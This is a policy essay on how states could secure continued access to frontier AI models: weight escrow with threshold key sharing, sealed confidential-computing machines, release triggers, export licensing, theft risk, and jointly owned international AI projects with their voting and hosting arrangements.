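The weights are useless without the software that serves them. Nvidia's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a guide to running models in protected machines, lists the parts of such a package, including the inference server, the libraries for the graphics processors and the start-up logic. The deposit also needs the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different filters, so depositing Fable without its filters would be roughly the same as depositing Mythos. The recipient's engineers also need documentation of the exact hardware and settings.

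An encrypted file looks the same whether it holds the latest model or random numbers, so the custodians have to test it. They could start the model using only the deposited files, with no help from the provider's staff, ask it several hundred questions and compare its answers with those the commercial service gives on the same day. They would then record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is altered, so that the provider could not later substitute a weaker model without being noticed. Once a year the recipient should run a real service from the deposit for a weekend to measure the time between the custodians' decision and the first answer.

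The encrypted file should already be in the recipient's country, on the machines that would run it. Then only the key has to arrive after a cutoff, and a 256-bit key is short enough to read out over the telephone. The machines would also have to work with no link to the provider, because local hosting alone is not enough. After the June suspension, the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warned that hosting on French soil might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cutoff of American services. One Google product, for example, runs a Gemini model on the customer's own hardware and network, but it checks in with Google constantly and shuts down if the link fails for more than 30 minutes.

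### Five custodians and one key

If one custodian held the key, a government would need to pressure only one institution. If five custodians each held a necessary piece, any one of them could block a release. Threshold secret sharing is a compromise that splits the key into five shares, so that any three reveal the key but any two reveal nothing.

If the key is 7, the provider picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The first custodian gets the curve's height at *x* = 1, which is 12. The second gets its height at *x* = 2, which is 21, and the other three get 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. The first two alone can work out only that the key is the third share minus 27, and they do not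 know the third share. Real systems use very large numbers and a type of arithmetic in which two shares do not narrow the range of possible keys at all.

Suppose each custodian is willing to act on a justified request with probability 0.8, and a thief can steal each share with probability 0.05. There are ten ways to choose three custodians from five, so the chance that exactly three are willing is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. Adding the chances of exactly four (41.0%) and all five (32.8%) gives about a 94% chance that at least three are willing. The same method gives the other figures.

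| Shares needed | Justified release succeeds | Key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three looks like the best choice. Requiring only two would add five percentage points to the chance of a release but make a leak about twenty times as likely.

All these figures assume that the custodians decide independently, and political pressure would break that assumption. A government that had ordered a cutoff would threaten all five custodians at once, much as Washington pressed Qatar over the Iranian money. If the threats reduced each custodian's willingness from 0.8 to 0.3, the three-share rule would succeed only 16% of the time. A shared weakness could also connect the thefts. If all five custodians keep their shares in the same make of safe, and there is a 5% chance that a thief knows a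 flaw in it, the risk of a leak rises from 0.1% to about 5%. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which compares ways of holding identity records in escrow in China, notes that the independence of state-appointed custodians is "institutional, not mathematical".

The best defence is to choose custodians that do not all depend on the same thing. A court in one country, a central bank in another and an international agency would be harder to intimidate all at once than five companies that all need American banks. But the US government would also have to accept the custodians, and it would be unlikely to accept institutions it could not influence.

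### An ordinary copy or a sealed machine

Once three custodians agree, they could give the recipient the key, and the recipient would then have an ordinary copy of the model. Or they could send their shares of the key to a sealed machine that runs the model without letting anyone read its weights.

Sealed machines rely on confidential computing, in which a processor protects part of its memory even from the people who administer the machine. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps. The provider encrypts the weights and places the key in a key store, which can be on the customer's premises, along with rules for releasing it. When the customer starts the machine, a verifier sends it a new random number. The machine returns evidence about its processors, firmware and software, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse old evidence. If the evidence matches the approved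 list, the key store sends the key into the protected memory, the only place where the weights become readable. In Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, a separate "key-release authority" applies the rules, and the custodians could take that role.

The encryption slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Companies already sell something similar. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, offers Gemini on a server that can run with no outside connection. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the server has eight Nvidia processors and keeps the model only in memory that empties when the power goes off.

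An ordinary copy of the weights carries a much higher risk of theft and misuse than a copy in escrow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once a model has been downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor its use or update its safeguards, and the new owner can remove those safeguards and share the altered model. A contract forbidding this would be weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that Meta's open models were used for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

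A sealed machine reduces the risk of theft, but less than its sellers suggest. VentureBeat's article, which relies on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, describes a vault that protects the model even from someone who has the hardware. But Nvidia, which has an interest in promoting its own technology, excludes physical attacks from the threats it protects against. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that someone with access to the device can recover readable weights from the processors' memory by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware. The cloud company guards the machines in an ordinary data centre, but machines in escrow might stand for years in a building controlled by the recipient, which has a motive to copy the model and perhaps a national laboratory to help.

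Better hardware is still mostly a research project. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judges that protected environments are workable now for smaller models but that frontier-scale systems need stronger protection around the graphics processors. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. A tamper-proof module for storing weights, which the field would still have to design and build, came eighth. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss chips with an added processor that could prove to other states what the chip has done and will do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using such chips to ensure that only named chips can decrypt the weights. Until this hardware exists, the custodians would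 need their own guards and inspectors in the building.

The recipient would prefer an ordinary copy, which it can test and keep running for as long as its chips last. It should have much less confidence in a sealed machine. Nvidia's instructions require the system to refuse to run if any check fails, so a wrong firmware version could leave a ministry without the model during a crisis. Google's connected product also needs a subscription to an Intel service, so Washington could order either company to cut off service. If Cirrascale's server detects tampering, it disables itself and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google, which would be a problem for a customer they had just cut off. A recipient could reduce these risks with a local verifier, spare machines and regular drills. It should also make sure that the key store can restart the model after a power failure without a new vote by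 the custodians.

The model itself can also be divided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement in which one monitored data centre computes a small but essential part of every answer, such as one layer of the model, and other machines do the rest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) traces the idea of splitting a model's parameters among several parties to a 2018 proposal. The recipient would never hold the whole model, so it could not steal the model by opening its own machines. But the custodian would have to be willing to help compute every answer, whereas custodians who hold a key need the courage to release it only once.

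### What triggers a release, and who decides

The custodians should be able to observe the trigger themselves. They could send test requests to the commercial service from inside the recipient's country every few minutes. If most of these failed for 72 hours, and no tribunal had found the recipient in breach, they would release the key, whether the cause was a government order, a bankruptcy or a change of company policy. The rules of the nuclear fuel banks, by contrast, exclude commercial failures. With an agreed minimum speed and test score, the same requests could also detect rationing or a downgrade.

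An order like the one of June 2026 is a harder case, because Washington said the model itself was unsafe. If that is true, releasing the deposited weights would spread the danger. The agreement could make the release depend on whether the provider government also withdraws the model from its own citizens. If it does, the custodians would release the previous version, and if it bars only foreigners, they would release the current one. The June order barred only foreigners, so the custodians would have released Fable 5. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and the recipient should then insist that the exception expire after, say, 30 days.

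*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could leave assets with a third party as security for its own promises, and lists who decides on their return among the main difficulties of escrow. For model weights, the hardware determines whether arbitrators can hear a dispute after the release or must hear it before. If the weights are in a sealed machine, the custodians can release them first, because they can shut the model off again if the recipient loses. A mistaken release then lasts a few weeks. An ordinary copy can't be recovered once it is given out, so the hearing has to come first, and the recipient goes without the service until it ends. Both sides should name the arbitrators when they sign the agreement, since a government that wants to cause delay could otherwise spend months appointing them.

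If the custodians had to renew a temporary release every month, with a 94% chance of approval each time, it would have only about a 70% chance of getting through six renewals. It would be better for the release to continue automatically unless three custodians vote to end it. A custodian afraid of Washington could then protect the recipient by not voting.

### Keeping the deposit current

Each new model needs a new deposit, perhaps within two weeks of its first sale anywhere. Under Nvidia's scheme, even a change to a driver or to the inference server changes the evidence the machine produces, and someone has to approve the new version before the key store releases keys to it. A provider that updates its software every few days could not get every version approved this way, so a quarterly schedule is more realistic.

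For customers who never connect their machines to anything, Cirrascale wipes the old server and brings a new one with the new model. In an escrow, the old server should stay until the new one has passed its tests. If a deposit is late, the recipient still has the previous model and an early warning that its supplier may be about to break the agreement.

Even with prompt deposits, the model would start to fall out of date on the day of the cutoff. Local versions may be behind from the start, since Google's documentation for its connected product lists only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so a year after a cutoff the deposited model might be no better than one that anyone can download for free.

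This objection is right about long cutoffs, but a deposit can still be very valuable in a short one. In the earlier example, a reserve raised the value of a cutoff year from −20 to 0, which made reliance worthwhile at any yearly risk below 40%. If a deposit kept services running well enough to make such a year worth 5, that limit would rise to 80%, provided the state could restore access or find another supplier within about a year.

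### Chips, power and export law

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that states keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, because a government may also restrict the channels that distribute open models. The paper notes that Moonshot, the developer of the open model Kimi K3, advises running it on at least 64 linked accelerators (AI chips). The escrow agreement therefore has to cover the machines and their electricity as well as the model. Until it needs the machines, the recipient could use them for open models or rent them out on condition that it can reclaim them within a day.

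Export law is a more serious obstacle. Sending weights abroad is much easier to describe as an export than answering a foreigner's question over the internet, which only doubtfully counted as one. American rules can also cover later transfers between foreigners, so a custodian in Geneva might break them by releasing a key. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A deposit that the US government had not licensed would be one of them.

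The best answer is a single licence, granted at the time of the deposit, that covers both the deposit and any later release. Washington could revoke it afterwards, but the encrypted file and the shares would already be abroad, and stopping the release would mean punishing institutions in several countries. The main difficulty is getting Washington to grant such a licence, since it would mainly weaken Washington's own power to order a cutoff. Washington might grant one for a model with full safeguards, or for one a generation old, to keep a customer that would otherwise build its own model, but it seems very unlikely to do so for Mythos.

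### Theft and cheating

A provider cannot withdraw stolen weights as it could a service, and the risk of theft grows with every site that holds a copy. If 20 states each had a sealed machine with a 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 18%. Keeping the file and the shares in different places helps before a release, since a thief would need both, but once the model is running, someone can attack the machine itself. A few well-guarded sites that several recipients share would be safer than one in each country.

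Part of the risk of theft exists even without a deposit, because companies' own data centres are also vulnerable. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the level of security needed to stop criminal groups or dishonest employees. Depositing the previous generation of a model would greatly reduce the harm from a theft, but it would provide a weaker fallback. That seems a reasonable trade-off for most public services.

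A state might also break its conditions secretly, wait for the provider to cut it off, and then demand the deposit while claiming to be innocent. If the deposit were an ordinary copy of the weights, the state could keep the model permanently. A sealed machine would give it the model only until the arbitrators ruled against it, and a single corrupt custodian could not extend that time. The state could still copy the weights in the weeks before the ruling, so the custodians' inspectors should be in the building before the key arrives.

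## Jointly owned compute and jointly built models

A model in escrow still belongs to someone else, and the recipient can use it only after access has been cut off. A state that owned part of the developer would have a vote before that happened. Several proposals since 2023 would give states a share of control, some in partnership with the United States and others to avoid relying on it.

### Who would own the projects

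*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most exclusive project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people can. MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced AI because its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing. The United States and China might lead it, but any country could join. Belfield's partnership would be narrower, starting with a pilot among the United States, its allies and their companies. They would invest more if the pilot worked, and seek agreements with adversaries only at the end.

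The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". It proposes nine founding countries. Five already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the chip industry depends on the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

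Other proposals would pool the resources of countries that cannot reach the frontier alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) published at Oxford, argues for a partnership of mid-sized economies. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who both contributed to that memo, propose starting with a small group and admitting more countries as the shared institutions mature. Days after the June suspension, Leicht (2026) worked out in *The Moonshot* what it would take for such a group to build a true frontier model, though he doubts that it will happen.

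| Proposal | Members | Sites | Funding | Members' access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | One secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore | Member states | A share of the benefits, starting with scientific results |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Facilities with strict security | Public and private, growing after a pilot | Possibly the weights, held by a licensed host in each country |
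| Forethought's plan | Nine founders; other states and large companies can buy in | Half the computing power in the United States, half in other founding countries | Members invest in proportion to their shares | Use of the models, profits and the right to buy advanced chips |
| Oxford blueprint | Mid-sized economies | A few core facilities | Money and contributions in kind | Guaranteed, cheap use, probably under licence |
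| Uppsala proposal | A small group at first | Data centres in several countries | Shared costs | Guaranteed use of the partnership's models |
| Leicht's project | The EU, Canada and Australia; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | Several host countries | About $500 billion, mostly from treasuries | Governments first; outside funders get guaranteed access without full votes |

A more drastic plan from 2026 would place most of the world's frontier computing power at a few remote sites under an international organisation. The organisation would have a strong executive like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. Members would receive quotas of computing power that could reflect population and need. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could shut the machines down.

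The Oxford blueprint leaves voting rules to the founding members and mainly recommends fast decision-making. Forethought proposes a voting formula adapted from a 1960s satellite organisation.

### Votes tied to use

Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat's members shared control under interim agreements that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technology.

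Intelsat members had votes in proportion to their use of the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the US share. But fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% on top of the US vote, so the United States needed support from at least some European members. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as budgets or launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Australia and Japan together held. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

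Tying votes to use suits an access guarantee, because the states that would lose most from a cutoff get the most votes. But a state that has lost access uses nothing, so it would soon lose its votes too. To prevent this, the charter could count use over the previous five years, say, and freeze a member's share during a dispute.

Intelsat's permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. They also took management away from Comsat, the American company that had run it. Washington had agreed in advance to renegotiate because it wanted a quick start and expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that a government that expects its AI lead to grow would be less willing to make that trade. Intelsat also had the advantage, which an AI project would lack, that its satellites were in orbit, where no host government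 could seize them. Washington did, however, control the rockets that launched them.

In Forethought's plan for AI, the United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether a non-member is in good standing, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

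The two-thirds rule protects the allies less than it appears to. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought all 23%, and the rule counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to meet the rule alone. Only the founders' rule would then restrain it. The United States could also block any new model by itself, because the other members cannot reach two-thirds without its 52%. But it would have to go without the model too, since members promise not to train rivals outside the project. That gives the allies more protection than foreign customers had after the June suspension.

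Shares without such votes do much less to guarantee access. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours wide international shareholding in AI companies, with measures to reduce the risk of government expropriation, as a more practical alternative to a project like Intelsat. This would spread the profits, but owning shares gives no right to the service, as Iran found with its stake in Eurodif.

### What a host can do whatever the charter says

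Putting MAGIC at a single site would make it easiest to guard against theft but also easiest for the host state to seize, because the host would control the building and the power supply. Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, which would somewhat weaken security and control.

Spreading the machines across several countries limits what any one host can seize. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the machines, losing one would leave the others with 80% of the computing power, and they could keep running the model if each site had its own copy. Forethought's plan puts half of the computing power in the United States, so if the United States defected, the other members would lose that half and perhaps the ability to train the next model.

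To discourage such a takeover, Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres, but this would also create new ways to interrupt the service. If any one government could use the switches alone, and each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a shutdown would be about 8.6% a year. A recipient that mainly wanted uninterrupted service might then be safer with a single provider government that had the same 1% chance of shutting it down.

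The project could also own the machines as an international organisation, with legal immunity from the host's courts and officials. Kazakhstan granted the IAEA this kind of protection for the uranium the agency stores there. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) explores a related idea, "digital embassies", as a way for countries to use AI infrastructure beyond their borders. Immunity would remove the host's legal excuse for seizing the machines and make a seizure an obvious breach. But a data centre, unlike stored uranium, depends on its host for a large and constant supply of electricity.

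Forethought would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. This is much like the secret sharing described for escrow. A host that seized an idle data centre could not start the models. But if the models were already running, their weights would be in the machines' memory, and the host might keep running them for itself.

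Of these remedies, only a member's right to its own copy of the model would still work if every shared site were lost, as long as the member had chips to run it. But once a member has a copy of the weights, it can't be taken back. The Oxford blueprint lets the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. MAGIC probably wouldn't hand out copies, because it would vet research carefully before sharing it even with scientists from its own member countries.

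### Chips that need several governments' approval

A joint project could build part of its charter into its AI chips. Aarne and Petrie discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a secure processor added to each chip would check a job against a set of rules before letting the chip run it. The rules might limit the size of training runs or reserve some capacity for each member. The secure processor would accept a new version of the rules only with enough digital signatures.

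Suppose seven governments each hold a signing key, and changing the rules requires five signatures. If the host government took over the building, it could not rewrite the rules to shut out the other six. Any three governments could block a change. The host could still unplug the chips, or try to break into them if it had enough time.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement from the same line of research, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would help stop a dangerous training run, since a vote might come too late, but it would be bad for a hospital that relies on the AI, because any key holder could interrupt the service. A charter could let one or two governments pause the training of a new model but require five signatures to stop inference on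 an approved one.

No manufacturer appears to sell such a chip, and only Nvidia can sign the firmware for Nvidia chips. Finke's own recommendations assume that governments will not have the shared keys.

### What exists and what it would cost

No group of states jointly owns a frontier developer, although Europe has shared supercomputers. Jupiter, in Germany, has 24,000 graphics processors and is part of a European programme that pools national and EU money. The EU also plans five "gigafactories", each with at least the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to the think tank interface, a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, which implies a total of about €60 billion.

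Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) estimate in the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute* that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026 and the United States about 1.4 million. If all confirmed and likely projects go ahead, Europe will have 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, which would raise Europe's capacity from about 9% of the American total to about 16%.

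Cost estimates differ mainly because they count different things. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, but a developer needs many experiments and several generations of both.

The items in Leicht's four-year budget for the whole enterprise add up to $486–511 billion. He allots $275–300 billion to about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and the data centres to hold them, and $65 billion to staff. Another $80 billion would go on electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep voters' support. Buying existing AI companies would cost $25 billion, as would renting computing power in the meantime. The rest covers energy and foreign coding agents.

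Leicht offers these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and some details are imprecise. For example, he sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost less than $5 billion at the salaries he gives. The chips matter far more. A Blackwell chip does the work of at least two H100s, so the project would need roughly twice the computing power that all of Europe expects to have in 2030.

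For comparison, four American companies planned to spend around $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brussels Signal's *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026). Leicht warns against reading too much into such figures, because those companies also serve billions of users. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring it to about $600 billion by December.

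### Training one model in several countries

Distributed training lets data centres in different places train the same model. Normally all the chips exchange their results after every small step, which requires very fast connections. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy for many steps and then merges it with the others. If the sites merge every thousand steps instead of every step, they send about a thousandth of the data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that several algorithms have achieved reductions at least that large.

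Leading companies already spread training over several of their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Those sites had one owner and excellent connections, though. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as xAI's Grok 4.

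A partnership of states would fall between these cases, with a handful of large sites and dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how a 10-gigawatt training run could use the spare capacity of 23 gas power plants, with a 4,800 km fibre network. Ten gigawatts is twice the power Belfield expected the largest training run to need by 2030. The paper's plan is only a design, however, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest models.

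Andersson Lipcsey and Negele conclude that distributed training would greatly ease Europe's power shortage, since several grids can each connect a smaller site at the same time. It would also make agreement easier, because more countries would get a data centre, but it would not give Europe more chips.

### Whether a joint project could reach the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues think it could. They point out that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier while spending much less than the leaders, and that a partnership could concentrate on promising new methods instead of matching American spending. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China. But that includes people who grew up in those countries and now work for American companies, and they would have to be willing to move.

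Leicht replies that the famously low cost figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments, the later stages of training or the coding agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. He also observes that Meta has struggled to keep up with the frontier despite its enormous resources, so money may not be enough. The think tank interface similarly objects to the gigafactories on the grounds that a lack of computing power is not the main reason Europe lags behind. The Future Society, a non-profit, lists slow grid connections, permits, a shortage of workers and public opposition as limits on how much Europe could build.

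The most serious obstacle is that a project meant to escape American control would need 3 million American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Washington could refuse both, and if it considers Fable too dangerous for foreigners, it has little reason to help them build a similar model. Leicht would have the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return, and he hopes Nvidia would lobby for the sale. He calls this a highly risky bet, since it would use up leverage that could otherwise help the members secure access to American models.

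On present evidence, a coalition of mid-sized economies could probably build a good model some months behind the frontier, but could reach the frontier only if the US government allowed it. A project that included the United States would have the chips it needed, but its largest member would be the government that the others fear could cut them off.

Leicht argues that a project that falls short of the frontier is pointless as a response to that fear, because a second-best model will not help if Washington withholds the best ones, and importing is cheaper if it doesn't. This claim is too strong. In the earlier bargaining example, a state could safely accept foreign access if it kept a fallback worth more than 2 a year, compared with 10 for the best foreign models. A jointly built model that is a year old could well be worth that much to most public services other than cyber defence, and the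 members could build it for far less than $500 billion.

### Majorities, departures and expulsions

Under joint ownership, a majority can still cut a member off, but a single member can't, which is usually an improvement. Abecassis and colleagues expect members with different interests to find it harder to agree to withhold technology. Suppose a project has ten equal members, and in any year each of nine has a 10% chance of wanting to cut off the tenth. If they decide independently, the chance that at least six want to do so in the same year is less than one in ten thousand. But governments often move together, especially under pressure from a powerful ally or after a shock such as a war.

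A majority may also exclude a country that has done nothing wrong. Forethought proposes leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, although the whole project needs chips made in Taiwan. Taiwan could apply to join later, but the founders would decide whether to admit it.

Requiring all nine other members to agree before an expulsion would prevent most wrongful cutoffs, but it would also let a real violator stay as long as one of them sided with it. A lower threshold, such as seven of the nine, would be more workable if an independent tribunal first had to find a breach and the accused member kept its access until then.

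Members can also leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, so most governments would want a clause. For a treaty that limits AI development, Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. He bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A joint project should ask a departing host for longer notice, since the fastest planned data centre of a gigawatt or more will take a year to build. The host would also have to keep the power on during the notice period.

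To discourage departures, Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start and forfeit it if they leave early. He worries that Washington would try to buy members off one at a time, for instance by offering Britain large data centres and exemption from export controls. But if a member cannot get its money back, its partners could exploit that by raising its charges or putting it last in the queue. The penalty should therefore depend on who broke the agreement. A member that walked out would lose its investment, while one that the others wrongly excluded would get its money back along with a copy of the current model.
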